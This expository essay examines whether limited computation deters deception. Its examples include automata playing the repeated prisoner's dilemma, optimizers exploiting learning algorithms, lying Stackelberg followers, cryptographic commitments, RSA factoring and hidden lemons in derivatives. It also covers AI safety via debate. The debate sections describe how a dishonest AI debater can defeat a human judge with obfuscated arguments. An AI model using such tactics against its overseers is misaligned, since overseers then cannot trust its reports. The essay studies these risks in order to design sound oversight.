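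In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) has each player choose a finite-state machine to play an infinitely repeated game. Players care first about their average payoff and, if two machines earn the same, prefer the one with fewer states, counting even states that are never used. Full cooperation is an equilibrium without this preference for fewer states, but not with it. If both players use tit for tat, neither ever defects, so neither uses the state that punishes defection. Each player would then prefer a machine without that state, but the other could defect against that machine without being punished.

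A threat survives this pressure only if it uses states that the machine needs anyway. For example, two players can take turns defecting while the other cooperates. Each machine stays in its defecting state until the other player has taken her turn to cooperate, so it needs no extra state for punishment. With the payoffs used here, each player averages 2 points, which is better than mutual defection but worse than the 3 points of full cooperation, which Rubinstein proved no solution can reach.

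His result depends on how memory use affects the players' preferences and on whether they can randomize. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) proved that if using memory lowers players' payoffs and they can choose their machines at random, the full range of equilibrium payoffs is possible again, including those from full cooperation.

Halpern and Pass also subtract points for using memory, and they found that this can support cooperation in a game of fixed length. In their model, each machine receives the opponent's previous move as an input, so it can play tit for tat without memory but needs memory to count the rounds. Defecting in the last round gains 2 points, and points are discounted by a factor of δ each round. Tit for tat is then an equilibrium in a game of N rounds if the penalty for using memory is at least 2δᴺ, provided that N is more than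 2 and δ is between 0.5 and 1. With δ = 0.95 and N = 100, a penalty of about 0.012 points is enough.

In that example, discounting removes most of the incentive to defect, because it shrinks the gain from a defection 100 rounds away to almost nothing. Without discounting, the points deducted for extra states have to offset the whole gain. The results below use the earlier payoffs, where a last-round defection gains one point. The opponent plays tit for tat for 100 rounds, and p is the number of points deducted for each state over the whole game.

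| Machine | States | Points | Points after paying for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 300 | 300 − p |
| Tit for tat | 2 | 300 | 300 − 2p |
| Cooperate 99 times, then defect | 100 | 301 | 301 − 100p |

The counting machine gains one more point than tit for tat but needs 98 more states, so it does worse if the penalty per state, p, is above 1/98 of a point. Halpern and Pass give the machines the opponent's last move as an input. This removes one state from each machine, so the threshold stays the same.

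The table also shows Rubinstein's problem. If players lose any payoff for using memory, always cooperating beats tit for tat, because it earns the same before the deduction and uses less memory. A deduction large enough to stop a player from counting rounds also stops her from keeping the memory she needs to punish defection, unless that memory is exempt.

The penalty on memory needed to deter a last-round defection rises with the stakes. If that defection gained 1,000 points in a 100-round game, the penalty would have to exceed 10 points per state. The threshold falls as the game gets longer, to about a millionth of a point per state for a one-point gain in a game of a million rounds. That would be encouraging if the penalty really depended on the number of states. If it depends on the number of bits, the threshold for a one-point gain in a 100-round game is 1/6 of a point per bit, because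 counting to 100 takes six more bits than tit for tat. Counting to a million takes only 19 more bits than tit for tat, so the threshold is still about 1/19 of a point per bit. Lengthening the game therefore helps very little, and a few bits of computer memory cost practically nothing.

A player may not need to remember the round number. Halpern and Pass suggest an experiment that shows players a counter of the rounds remaining. If people then behave differently, keeping count themselves probably took effort. They point out that competitive swimmers use such counters for their laps. A player who plans to defect at the end can also keep track with any clock, calendar or written contract with an end date.

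Cooperation through the last round also requires that using memory lower both players' payoffs. Halpern and Pass find that if it lowers only one player's payoff, there is an equilibrium in which that player plays tit for tat, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects.

### What the models leave out

Most of these theorems assume deterministic machines, which always make the same move in the same state. Neyman thought that his cooperative equilibrium would probably remain an equilibrium if players could also use machines that randomize, but he said the full set of equilibrium payoffs for such machines was unknown. He also suggested studying machines whose moves can depend on the round number as well as their state. Such a machine doesn't need states to count rounds, so a single state is enough to cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect.

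Noise is a more serious practical problem. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticizes equilibria that work by exhausting a machine's memory as "highly non-robust". In the business-card scheme, a single misread move can make an honest player look like a cheat, and the punishment lasts for the rest of the game. A more forgiving scheme would avoid this, but it might also let cheats pass off a defection as an error.

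The models also leave out the effort of choosing a machine. Rubinstein explicitly excludes the effort of working out which rule to use, Ben-Porath separates the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of selecting it, and Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their players choose the best machine without effort. In the inequality G < F + K, these models either limit K, the effort of keeping up the deception, or deduct it from payoffs, and they set F, the effort of finding the deception, to zero. The voting theorems instead count F and set K to zero.

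Including the computation needed to choose a strategy could strengthen the barrier. In an earlier version of *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, Chen and Tang (2015) proved that deciding whether any reply to an opponent's strategy earns at least a given total can be NP-complete, even if the opponent's strategy runs in polynomial time. They also proved, under a plausible assumption in complexity theory, that the best reply can require more than any fixed multiple of the memory needed to run the opponent's strategy and count the rounds.

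As in voting, however, these results concern the worst case. The best reply to tit for tat is obvious, and so is the best reply to most strategies simple enough for people to recommend to one another. Chen and Tang also found that giving players more computing time can create some equilibria while destroying others, so more time does not always affect play in the same way.

### Language models in the final round

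Experiments with language models can help show whether cooperation depends on the difficulty of counting. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in ten-round games, where keeping count should be easy. Some models cooperated at first and defected in the final round, while others defected throughout, whatever their opponents did. A third group cooperated most of the time even in round ten, when no one could punish a defection. By comparison, people typically cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

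Memory limits are unlikely to explain cooperation at the end of such a short game. The cooperative models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning, so they may have been trained to value cooperation for its own sake. They may instead have failed to apply backward induction, and the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

There is some evidence that smaller models fail to reason about when to defect. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. The largest instruction-tuned model cooperated more when the prompt gave a probability of another round than when it gave a fixed number of rounds, but it did not use backward induction, which means working backwards from the last round. Smaller models responded the same way to both prompts. Because other researchers had reported last-round defection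 in larger frontier models, the paper suggests that backward induction may emerge as models get larger. If that is right, some of the smaller models' cooperation came from failing to work out when defection would benefit them, and it would disappear as models improved.

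## Deceiving an opponent who learns from past behaviour

In an equilibrium between automata, neither player is mistaken about how the other plays. But many players predict an opponent's next move from her past moves, and an opponent who knows this can build a misleading record and then profit from it. Ahmadi and colleagues study this kind of deception in repeated games between an optimizer, who plans ahead, and a learner, who adjusts to past play by a fixed rule. In most of their results the optimizer knows the rule.

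Their learners are count-based, so the learner's next move depends on how often the optimizer has played each action but not on the order. The main example is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Before each round, an ERM learner calculates what each of its own actions would have earned in total against the optimizer's past moves, and plays the action with the highest total. This would be the best policy if the optimizer drew every move at random from the same distribution, and she profits by letting the learner act as if she were doing so.

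The benchmark for honest play is the most she could earn by announcing a fixed probability for each of her actions and sticking to it, while the learner gives its best reply. Game theorists call the strategy that earns this amount her Stackelberg strategy. The deception bonus is how much more she earns in total from her best sequence of moves than from her Stackelberg strategy. It corresponds to G in the inequality, with no allowance for detection, because a learner with a fixed rule never becomes suspicious.

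### A gain from alternating two moves

In one game, the optimizer plays a or b, and the learner either guesses which or sits out. The learner wins a point from the optimizer if it guesses right and loses a point to the optimizer if it guesses wrong. If it sits out, it gets a tiny reward and the optimizer gets nothing. The optimizer alternates between b and a, starting with b.

| Round | Optimizer's record | Learner's choice | Optimizer's move | Optimizer's gain |
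|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | Guesses a (its default) | b | 1 |
| 2 | b once | Guesses b | a | 1 |
| 3 | a once, b once | Sits out | b | 0 |
| 4 | a once, b twice | Guesses b | a | 1 |
| 5 | a twice, b twice | Sits out | b | 0 |

The last two rows then essentially repeat for the rest of the game. Over 100 rounds the optimizer earns 51 points, and no other sequence earns more. Honest play earns her nothing, because the learner sits out if she announces equal probabilities and guesses her more likely move otherwise. The deception bonus is therefore 51 points, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds even though no single payoff exceeds one point.

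Finding this deception takes almost no computation. A child might notice the pattern, but the learner cannot, because it ignores the order of moves.

The optimizer can gain from planning ahead without deceiving the learner. In another of the games, action *b* always earns her more than *a* in the current round, but after she plays *a*, the learner responds in a way that makes *b* much more valuable. Always playing *b* earns her 1 point a round, while alternating earns her nothing in one round and, say, 10 points in the next. But she could earn almost as much by announcing that she will play *a* slightly more than half the time, so the deception bonus is close to zero. In some games it is exactly zero, for instance when one of the learner's actions is best whatever the optimizer does.

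### A deception that takes 12,901 rounds

Some deceptions need far more preparation. In a game based on the prime numbers 11, 13, 17 and 19, the optimizer has one ordinary action for each prime and a fifth action called Done. She earns a prize only if both players choose Done in the same round, an outcome that harms the learner.

The learner's other actions come in pairs. In the first pair, one action earns 11 points whenever the optimizer plays her first action and loses 13 whenever she plays her second. The other action loses 11 and earns 13 in those same cases. Unless the total gains and losses cancel exactly, one of the pair has a better record than Done, and the learner prefers it. Two more pairs work the same way, with the optimizer's third or fourth action in place of her second.

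The optimizer must therefore play her four ordinary actions 4,199, 3,553, 2,717 and 2,431 times, so that each count multiplied by its prime equals 46,189. That takes 12,900 rounds, and she collects the prize in round 12,901. She can do this only once, because after that loss the learner never plays Done again.

Ahmadi and colleagues use such games to prove that repeating a short pattern of moves cannot guarantee even a small fixed fraction of the best total. But the right counts are easy to calculate by multiplying primes. In the inequality, F is tiny compared with K, the loss from keeping up the deception for 12,900 unpaid rounds. If the game is shorter than 12,900 rounds, or the learner remembers fewer rounds than that, the agent cannot win the prize, however much computing power it has.

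### When the best deception is hard to find

In other games, the search itself is hard. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that, even in zero-sum games, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best total payoff against an ERM learner unless P = NP.

Their proof uses the same kind of logic puzzle as the proof for second-order Copeland. For each variable, the optimizer has one action for "true" and one for "false". She also has an action called Done, which again wins a prize if the learner plays it too. The learner has an action for each variable, an action for each clause, and Done. The game lasts one round longer than the number of variables. If the optimizer sets a variable twice or leaves a clause unsatisfied, the learner's action for that variable or clause ends up with a better record than Done. The learner therefore plays Done in the final round only if the optimizer's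 earlier moves solve the puzzle.

With 30 variables, the game lasts 31 rounds. Apart from the prize, her payoffs total at most 1,798 points, so with a prize of 3,600 she cannot get even half of the best total without solving the puzzle. The proof depends on this one very large payoff. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether the problem remains hard in zero-sum games with whole-number payoffs that are small compared with the number of rounds.

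The difficulty also depends on the number of actions, much as it depends on the number of candidates in voting. Because the learner ignores the order of moves, the optimizer can use dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from solutions to smaller ones. For each possible set of counts of how often she has played each action, she records the highest total she could have earned in reaching it. With three actions and 100 rounds, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences but only 176,851 sets of counts, so a laptop can find the best sequence. With twenty actions, there are about 3 × 10²² sets of counts, far too many for this method.

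A learner with a short memory is also easy to exploit. If it remembers three rounds and the optimizer has three actions, only 27 histories can affect its next move. The optimizer can find the most profitable cycle through these histories and repeat it. In a long game with no negative payoffs, her total payoff then falls short of the best sequence's total by at most 84 times the largest single-round payoff, however many rounds there are.

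For longer memories, Ahmadi and colleagues give a method that earns at least half of the best total, again assuming that the optimizer's payoffs are never negative. It divides the game into blocks as long as the learner's memory. The best sequence must earn at least half of its total in either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks. The optimizer can therefore use one block to fill the learner's memory with a chosen record, and the next to profit from it. For a fixed number of actions, the computation grows only polynomially with the length of the memory. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that deception beats honest play, which might already earn 60% of the best total.

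The optimizer also needs to know something about the learner's rule. In the guessing game, if the learner remembers an odd number of rounds, then once its memory is full, an optimizer who alternates a and b wins every round. If the learner remembers an even number, it sees equal counts of a and b and always sits out. An optimizer who knows only that the learner uses one of several rules can prepare a sequence for each, try them out, and use the one that scores best more and more often. In a long game, this gives her at least close to half of the best total, provided she has a neutral action that clears the learner's memory.

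Ahmadi and colleagues estimated the typical size of the bonus by generating random games with payoffs between −1 and 1 and calculating the best deception against ERM, with 500 trials per setting. The average bonus was large in zero-sum games and rose with the number of actions. It was consistently small in general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss. The researchers suggest that general-sum games often contain an outcome that suits both players, which leaves less to gain from deception. In both kinds of game, the bonus grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

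### Learners that limit their own losses

ERM is a poor way to play against an opponent who can predict it. Suppose an ERM learner plays rock, paper, scissors and chooses rock when its options are tied. The optimizer can win every round by repeating the sequence paper, rock, scissors. After 99 rounds the learner has lost 99 points, though it would have broken even against the same moves by always playing rock.

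A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing its best single action against the same moves. Here the regret is 99. A no-regret learner's regret is guaranteed to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round tends to zero.

One standard no-regret method is multiplicative weights. It plays each action with a probability proportional to e^(ηS), where S is the total the action would have earned so far and η, the step size, sets how strongly the learner reacts. With η = 0.1, an action 10 points ahead of another is about 2.7 times as likely. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) point out in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* that the method becomes ERM when η is infinite, and ERM does not have the no-regret guarantee.

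In a zero-sum game, a no-regret learner limits what any optimizer can gain. Let V be the value of the game, which is the most the optimizer can guarantee herself in one round, and let R be the learner's maximum regret over T rounds. If she plays well, her total satisfies

TV ≤ total ≤ TV + R

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, explain how she can get close to the upper limit. Each round, she predicts how likely the learner is to choose each action and plays her best reply. This earns at least V a round, so her total is within R of the best possible. She does not need to plan ahead, and her average shortfall per round tends to zero.

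Against ERM, the same strategy still earns at least V a round, but R can grow in proportion to T, so the best total may be much higher. Finding a sequence that earns this higher total can be hard. Regret bounds also grow with the largest payoff, so in a hard game with 31 rounds and a prize of 3,600 points, even a no-regret learner's guarantee would be too weak to be useful.

With ordinary payoffs, the limit on the optimizer's gain can be quite strict. The bounds that Assos and colleagues proved for multiplicative weights imply that, if payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the learner has m actions, the optimizer can earn at most ln(m)/η + ηT/2 more than TV, however much computing power it has. With ten actions, 10,000 rounds and η = 0.01, that is about 280 points, or less than 0.03 a round. With a million rounds and η = 0.001, it is less than 0.003 a round.

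Simple strategies can achieve gains of this order. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) describes two sources of extra gains for the optimizer. The learner takes time to abandon its worse actions, and it reacts to each change in the optimizer's play one step late. The optimizer can exploit the first delay by playing the same mixed strategy throughout, which is hardly deception, and the second by alternating between two strategies.

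Outside zero-sum games, the learner's regret no longer limits the optimizer's total, because she can gain without the learner losing. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that planning against multiplicative weights can be hard in these games. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within cT points of the best total, for some constant c above zero, even if every payoff lies between −1 and 1. The earlier hardness result by Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis covered only ERM and ruled out only methods that come within a fixed number of points of the best total.

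However, the constant c may be small. The proof starts from a version of the travelling salesman problem in which all distances are 1 or 2, and the hardness result it uses rules out only methods that always find a tour within about 0.2% of the shortest. Assos and colleagues also list cases that other researchers have solved efficiently, including games with two actions per player, learners with a small memory, and some auctions and contracts. In repeated auctions, a seller who faces one of these learners can take nearly all of the item's value to the buyer.

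Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the hardness result to a wide range of learners that rarely play an action whose past record is much worse than another's. The problem remains hard even if the optimizer can randomize. But this is a worst-case result, based on specially constructed games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds. They leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make near-optimal planning easy.

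### Lying to a leader about one's preferences

A Stackelberg leader can also be deceived. To choose what to announce, she needs to know how the other player, the follower, will respond. If she learns his preferences by watching or questioning him, he can behave as if he had different ones.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that can be retold with an employer and a worker. The employer announces the probability that she will pay a bonus, and the worker then stays or leaves. The bonus is worth 1 to him, and another job is worth 0.1. The employer gains 1 if he stays without getting the bonus, and nothing otherwise. If she knows his preferences, she sets the probability at 0.1, which is just enough to keep him. If he convinces her that the other job is worth 0.99 to him, she sets it at 0.99, and his expected payoff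 rises almost tenfold.

The worker could think of this lie without a computer, but Birmpas and colleagues proved that a follower who knows the leader's payoffs can find the best lie in polynomial time in any such game. For each of his possible responses, he uses linear programming, a standard and fast method, to find the leader's strategy that would benefit him most while giving her at least as much as she could guarantee herself however he responded. He can then construct false preferences that lead her to choose the best of these strategies for him. Having to leave her that much limits his gain, and more computing power would not raise that limit.

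The leader may have a harder problem than the follower who deceives her. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), the follower can imitate any type on a known list. In one example, the leader is a ranger who can patrol only one of two areas, and the follower is a poacher who chooses which to raid. A type A poacher gains 3 from an unguarded raid on area 1 and 1/3 from one on area 2, while type B gains 1 from either. Both types lose 1 if the ranger is there. If the ranger knows the poacher is type A, she patrols area 1 three-quarters of the time, and he can expect to gain nothing. If he behaves like type B instead, she splits her time equally, and he can expect to gain 1 by raiding area 1. He only has to compare two types to find this lie.

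The ranger can prevent this deception by patrolling area 1 just over half the time when she thinks she faces type B. A real type B will then raid area 2, so an impostor has to do the same, and he can expect to lose about a third of a point there. Against a real type B, the ranger loses only about 0.005 points by patrolling this way.

Finding the leader's best defence is NP-hard, however, when there are many types. Gan and colleagues give a fast method that guarantees her 1/n of the best result when there are n types, and prove that no fast method can guarantee substantially more unless P = NP. The problem becomes manageable if there are only a few types, or if she can use lotteries and limits herself to policies that make honesty every type's best choice. Limited computation can therefore help the liar, and giving both sides more computation could make deception less rewarding.

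### Optimal and profitable deception

The hardness theorems for learners show that it is hard to find a sequence of actions that earns the best total or close to it. But an optimizer has a reason to deceive if she can find any sequence that beats honest play, and finding one can be easy even in the games constructed for the proofs.

In the 31-round game based on the logic puzzle, she can ignore the puzzle, predict the learner's next move by adding up its records, and play her best reply. This earns her 29 points in the first round and at least the value of the game, about 28, in every later round, so she beats honest play without solving the puzzle. But she may beat it by as little as one point, and she can't win the prize of 3,600 unless she solves the puzzle.

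In the games that Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use to prove hardness, the optimizer can also profit easily. Each game is based on a network, which one can picture as N people, some of whom are friends. For each person, the optimizer can build up a record that lures the learner into a certain action and then collect a reward. If she does this for two people who are friends, the learner's other actions become more attractive and the plan fails. Her best total therefore depends on finding a very large group of mutual strangers, which is NP-hard.

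Each stranger in the group adds about T/(6N) to her total, while honest play gives her at most T/(2N) under these payoffs. In a large enough game, any four mutual strangers are therefore enough for her to do better than honest play. If four exist, she can find them in polynomial time by checking every group of four people.

Simple deceptions do not always earn more than honest play. Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, tested one against a learner that favours actions with a high average reward and gives some extra weight to those it has seldom tried. The deceiver first makes one of the learner's actions rewarding, then switches to a strategy that exploits the learner's preference for it. In a game chosen to suit this deception, it earned about 55,000 points more than honest play over 200,000 rounds. In random games with ten actions per player, the deception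 earned less than honest play on average.

Kocabay and colleagues also tried the trick, in the favourable game, on a learner that checks for sudden changes in its rewards. This learner escaped after three rounds, and the optimizer ended up 527 points worse off than if she had been honest. The learner was protected because it detected the change quickly, not because the deception was hard to compute.

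## Proofs, debates and contracts: whether the liar or the checker is limited

Cryptographers deliberately design problems that are too hard for cheats to solve, whereas elections and repeated games that are hard to exploit are usually that way by accident. Cryptographic systems are thus the strongest case for relying on limited computation. A proof system has computational soundness if passing off a false claim as proved would take an infeasible amount of computing power. Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau developed such systems in the 1980s. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) contrast this property with statistical soundness, which holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

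### Committing before the check

Suppose a city hires a laboratory to test 1,048,576 water samples for lead. The city can retest any sample but can afford only 1,000 retests. If it names 1,000 samples and asks for their results, the laboratory can test only those and invent the rest. So the city first makes the laboratory commit to all its results using a hash function, which is a fast calculation that turns any data into a short string, here of 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs that give the same string.

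1. The laboratory hashes each result, then hashes those strings in pairs, then hashes the new strings in pairs, and so on. After 20 rounds of pairing, a single string remains, called the root.
2. It sends the root to the city.
3. The city picks 1,000 samples at random.
4. For each one, the laboratory sends the result and the 20 other strings that the city needs to recalculate the root.
5. The city recalculates the root and retests the sample. If either fails to match, it rejects the whole report.

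If 1% of the results are false, the chance that 1,000 random picks include none of them is about 1 in 23,000. The laboratory can no longer adapt its results to the picks, unless it has found two sets of data with the same hash and can decide later which to reveal. Finding such a pair by trial takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

A spot check works here because a few false results do little harm, but one false step can invalidate a whole mathematical proof. In 1992 Joe Kilian solved this problem with a method based on the PCP theorem, which rewrites a proof so that any error is spread over many places. The prover commits to the rewritten proof, and the verifier then checks a few random positions.

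Silvio Micali then removed the need for a conversation. In his version, the prover hashes the root to determine which positions to reveal, so it cannot choose them freely, and anyone can check the proof later. However, this gives a dishonest laboratory more chances to cheat. It could change one invented result, get a new root and a new set of picks, and repeat this until the picks missed every false result. That would take only about 23,000 attempts with 1,000 picks, but around 2¹²⁸ attempts with about 8,800. Chen and colleagues note that descendants of Kilian's and Micali's methods are already widely used.

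### A difficulty that the designer sets

The length of the hash is a security parameter, a number the designer can raise to make cheating harder. Every two extra bits double the work of finding a matching pair but barely slow down an honest laboratory. Election organizers have no comparable parameter to raise.

Cryptographers also choose which instances a cheat has to solve. In the RSA signature scheme, the owner of a key picks two large prime numbers at random, keeps them secret and publishes their product. She needs the primes to sign a message, but anyone can check her signature with the product. A forger who could factor the product could sign false statements in her name. As far as anyone knows, nearly every product of two large random primes is hard to factor, whereas hard instances of voting manipulation seem to be rare. But nobody has proved that factoring such products is hard, and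 a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that it is.

Factoring records give some idea of the remaining margin. The record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored the 862-bit challenge number RSA-260, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). Scientific American pointed out that anyone could confirm the answer with a single division. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic raised the record to 896 bits, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Neither record needed a new factoring method. PostQuantum.com credits AI coding agents with both records, for adapting existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, but Scientific American reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI and noted conflicting accounts.

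Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, calculates that an 862-bit key has a security level of 74 bits, meaning that breaking it takes about as much work as trying 2⁷⁴ keys of an ordinary cipher. The usual formula for the fastest known factoring method gives these comparisons:

| Key length | Work to factor, compared with 896 bits |
|---|---|
| 829 bits | About one-seventh |
| 896 bits | 1 |
| 1,024 bits | About 30 times |
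| 2,048 bits | About 30 billion times |

Weis warned that many organizations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. Current practice requires at least 2,048 bits, according to SciTechDaily, so the margin for new keys is still wide. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes signing roughly eight times slower and forgery about a billion times slower.

But a longer key protects only future signatures. If a company signed a contract with a 1,024-bit key in 2005, someone who factors that key can produce a different contract with an equally valid signature. A much better factoring method could also make forgery feasible at every practical key length. A large enough quantum computer would do so, because it could factor in polynomial time. And a thief who steals the secret primes can forge signatures without factoring the key.

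### When the buyer has to find the flaw

Cryptographers design systems in which checking is easy and cheating is hard, but the seller of a financial product may be able to do the reverse. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) studies derivatives, which are contracts whose payouts depend on other assets, such as mortgages. It shows how a seller who knows which assets are bad can hide them from buyers with limited computing power.

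In a simplified version of their model, 100 of 10,000 mortgages are lemons, which are certain to default, and each of the others has a 10% chance of defaulting. Buyers know these figures, but only the seller knows which mortgages are lemons. She creates 10,000 products, each covering 100 mortgages, and a product pays in full unless more than 18 of its mortgages default.

If the seller assigned the mortgages at random, each product would contain about one lemon and would fail about 1% of the time. But she can put ten lemons in each of 100 products and spread the remaining lemons over the others. Those 100 products then fail 55% of the time.

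Buyers can see which mortgages each product covers. No single product looks odd to them, because they can't recognize a lemon, and no single mortgage looks odd, because each still appears in 100 products. The only trace is that a certain group of 100 products has 1,000 links to a certain group of 100 mortgages, where chance would produce about 100 links. A buyer who tried every group of 100 products would have to check more than 10²⁴¹ of them.

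This is the densest-subgraph problem, which is to find the part of a network with the most links among all parts of a given size. The problem is NP-hard, but that alone would not protect the seller, since her particular network might be easy. Arora and colleagues therefore assume typical-case hardness, which means that no fast method can distinguish a random network from one in which somebody has planted a dense patch of a suitable size. Standard methods can find a patch that is large or dense enough, so the seller has to limit how much she hides. Much like the owner of an RSA key, she builds a hard problem around a secret, chooses the problem's size, and does very little computation herself.

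Economists traditionally argue that derivatives reduce the harm from a seller's private knowledge, because she can sell the part of the income that depends least on what she knows and keep the rest. Arora and colleagues concluded that derivatives can increase the harm when buyers have limited computing power. Buyers who realize they cannot check the products will pay less for all of them, including those from honest sellers.

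Their result establishes what a seller could do, and it is not evidence that sellers did this before the financial crisis of 2008. It also depends on several features of the contract that a regulator or a careful buyer could change:

- The seller decides which mortgages go into which product. If she had to publish the list of mortgages first and let a public lottery assign them, she could not plant a pattern.
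- A product pays everything or nothing. If it paid in proportion to the mortgages that survived, buyers of the altered products would expect 81% of the full amount instead of 89%, which is a much smaller loss.
- Buyers can't tell which mortgages are bad. If they could afford to investigate the borrowers, they would only have to count the lemons in each product.

More computing power would also help the buyers, who could search for smaller patches, but it would do little for the seller, whose part is already easy. With RSA signatures, by contrast, more computing power helps the forger.

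### Letting two AI systems check each other

Like the buyers, people who supervise AI systems may be unable to find the flaws in a long piece of work. Commitments and hashes do not solve this problem, because good work often has no exact definition to check against. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI system to find the flaws. The two systems take turns arguing for their answers, a person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

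Irving and colleagues' debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The proposal adds an opponent to the argument that lying takes more computation, because the liar must find a story that survives attack by an equally capable system.

They illustrate the idea by counting primes. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are up to a billion. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but cannot count that far. Alice must also give the counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 30 rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests it.

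Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE this way if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge needs to inspect only about log n bits of the debate for a problem of size n, which is around 20 bits, up to a constant factor, when n is a million. But the debaters may need unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is false, and he may only be able to find out by counting the primes himself.

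Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two agents debated which digit an image showed. The agents took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a program trained to recognize digits from a few pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, so the experiment did not test fabrication. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that language models argued more persuasively when their own beliefs matched the position they had to defend, which gives some support to the central claim for these models.

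### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime. He picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it except itself. His opponent can run a fast test that proves RSA-2048 is not prime, so she knows that one of these two statements is false. To say which, she would need to know roughly where a factor lies, and if she could keep doing that as he divided the range further, she could factor the number. The same trick would have worked with RSA-260 until its factors became known on 3 September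 2026.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this type. They worried more about the ordinary physics questions they had been studying, because for every one they could construct a dishonest argument that looked like an honest one. The dishonest debater adds a plausible subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He argues that the subclaim supports his answer, and then defends the subclaim in the same way. Eventually he is either defending something true or has accumulated false assumptions from which he can easily derive the wrong answer.

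If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, checking 50 steps at random will find it only 5% of the time. The judge therefore has little evidence for telling such an argument from a long, correct one, because an honest debater's opponent can also claim that her argument contains a flaw he cannot find. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Obfuscation makes both F and K small in the inequality G < F + K, because the liar can construct the argument efficiently and defend it without knowing where its flaw lies. The honest debater needs a large amount of computation to find the flaw, so a limit on computation helps the liar. Giving both debaters more computing power would help the honest one find the flaw in any one argument, but the liar could respond with a longer argument.

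### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring a debater to write out the whole argument. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater, Alice, lists every study she considered and explains every decision to include or exclude one. The other debater, Bob, goes through the list and objects to a single step, such as her claim that a study has a methodological flaw. A person then judges only that step.

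Their theorem covers any question that can be answered by a computation of T steps, some of which require human judgement. The honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, which is not much more than T. The judge needs only a constant number of human judgements, however large T is. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, because every step is in the open and an honest opponent can redo each one.

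The protocol lets the judge question separate copies of each debater, which stops a debater from adjusting earlier answers to suit later ones. Without the separate copies, the judge's working time also grows with the amount of memory the computation uses.

Real human judgements vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which the answer to each question is a matter of probability. This version further assumes that if the probabilities of individual judgements shift by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ for some number K. The number of human judgements grows with K², so it is constant if K is, but it can still be large. Even with K = 1, the judge must draw about 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step under the formula in their published protocol.

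The main limitation is the length of the argument. There must be a complete version that people could check with enough time, and the AI system must be able to produce it. A system that reached its answer through intuition, or through concepts that people lack, may have no such argument. An honest system would then be unable to prove its case, regardless of how much computing power the liar had.

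### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that the debaters reveal only in part. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each subclaim is and how they depend on one another, but he does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains points if she is right and loses them if she is wrong, in proportion to Bob's error. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

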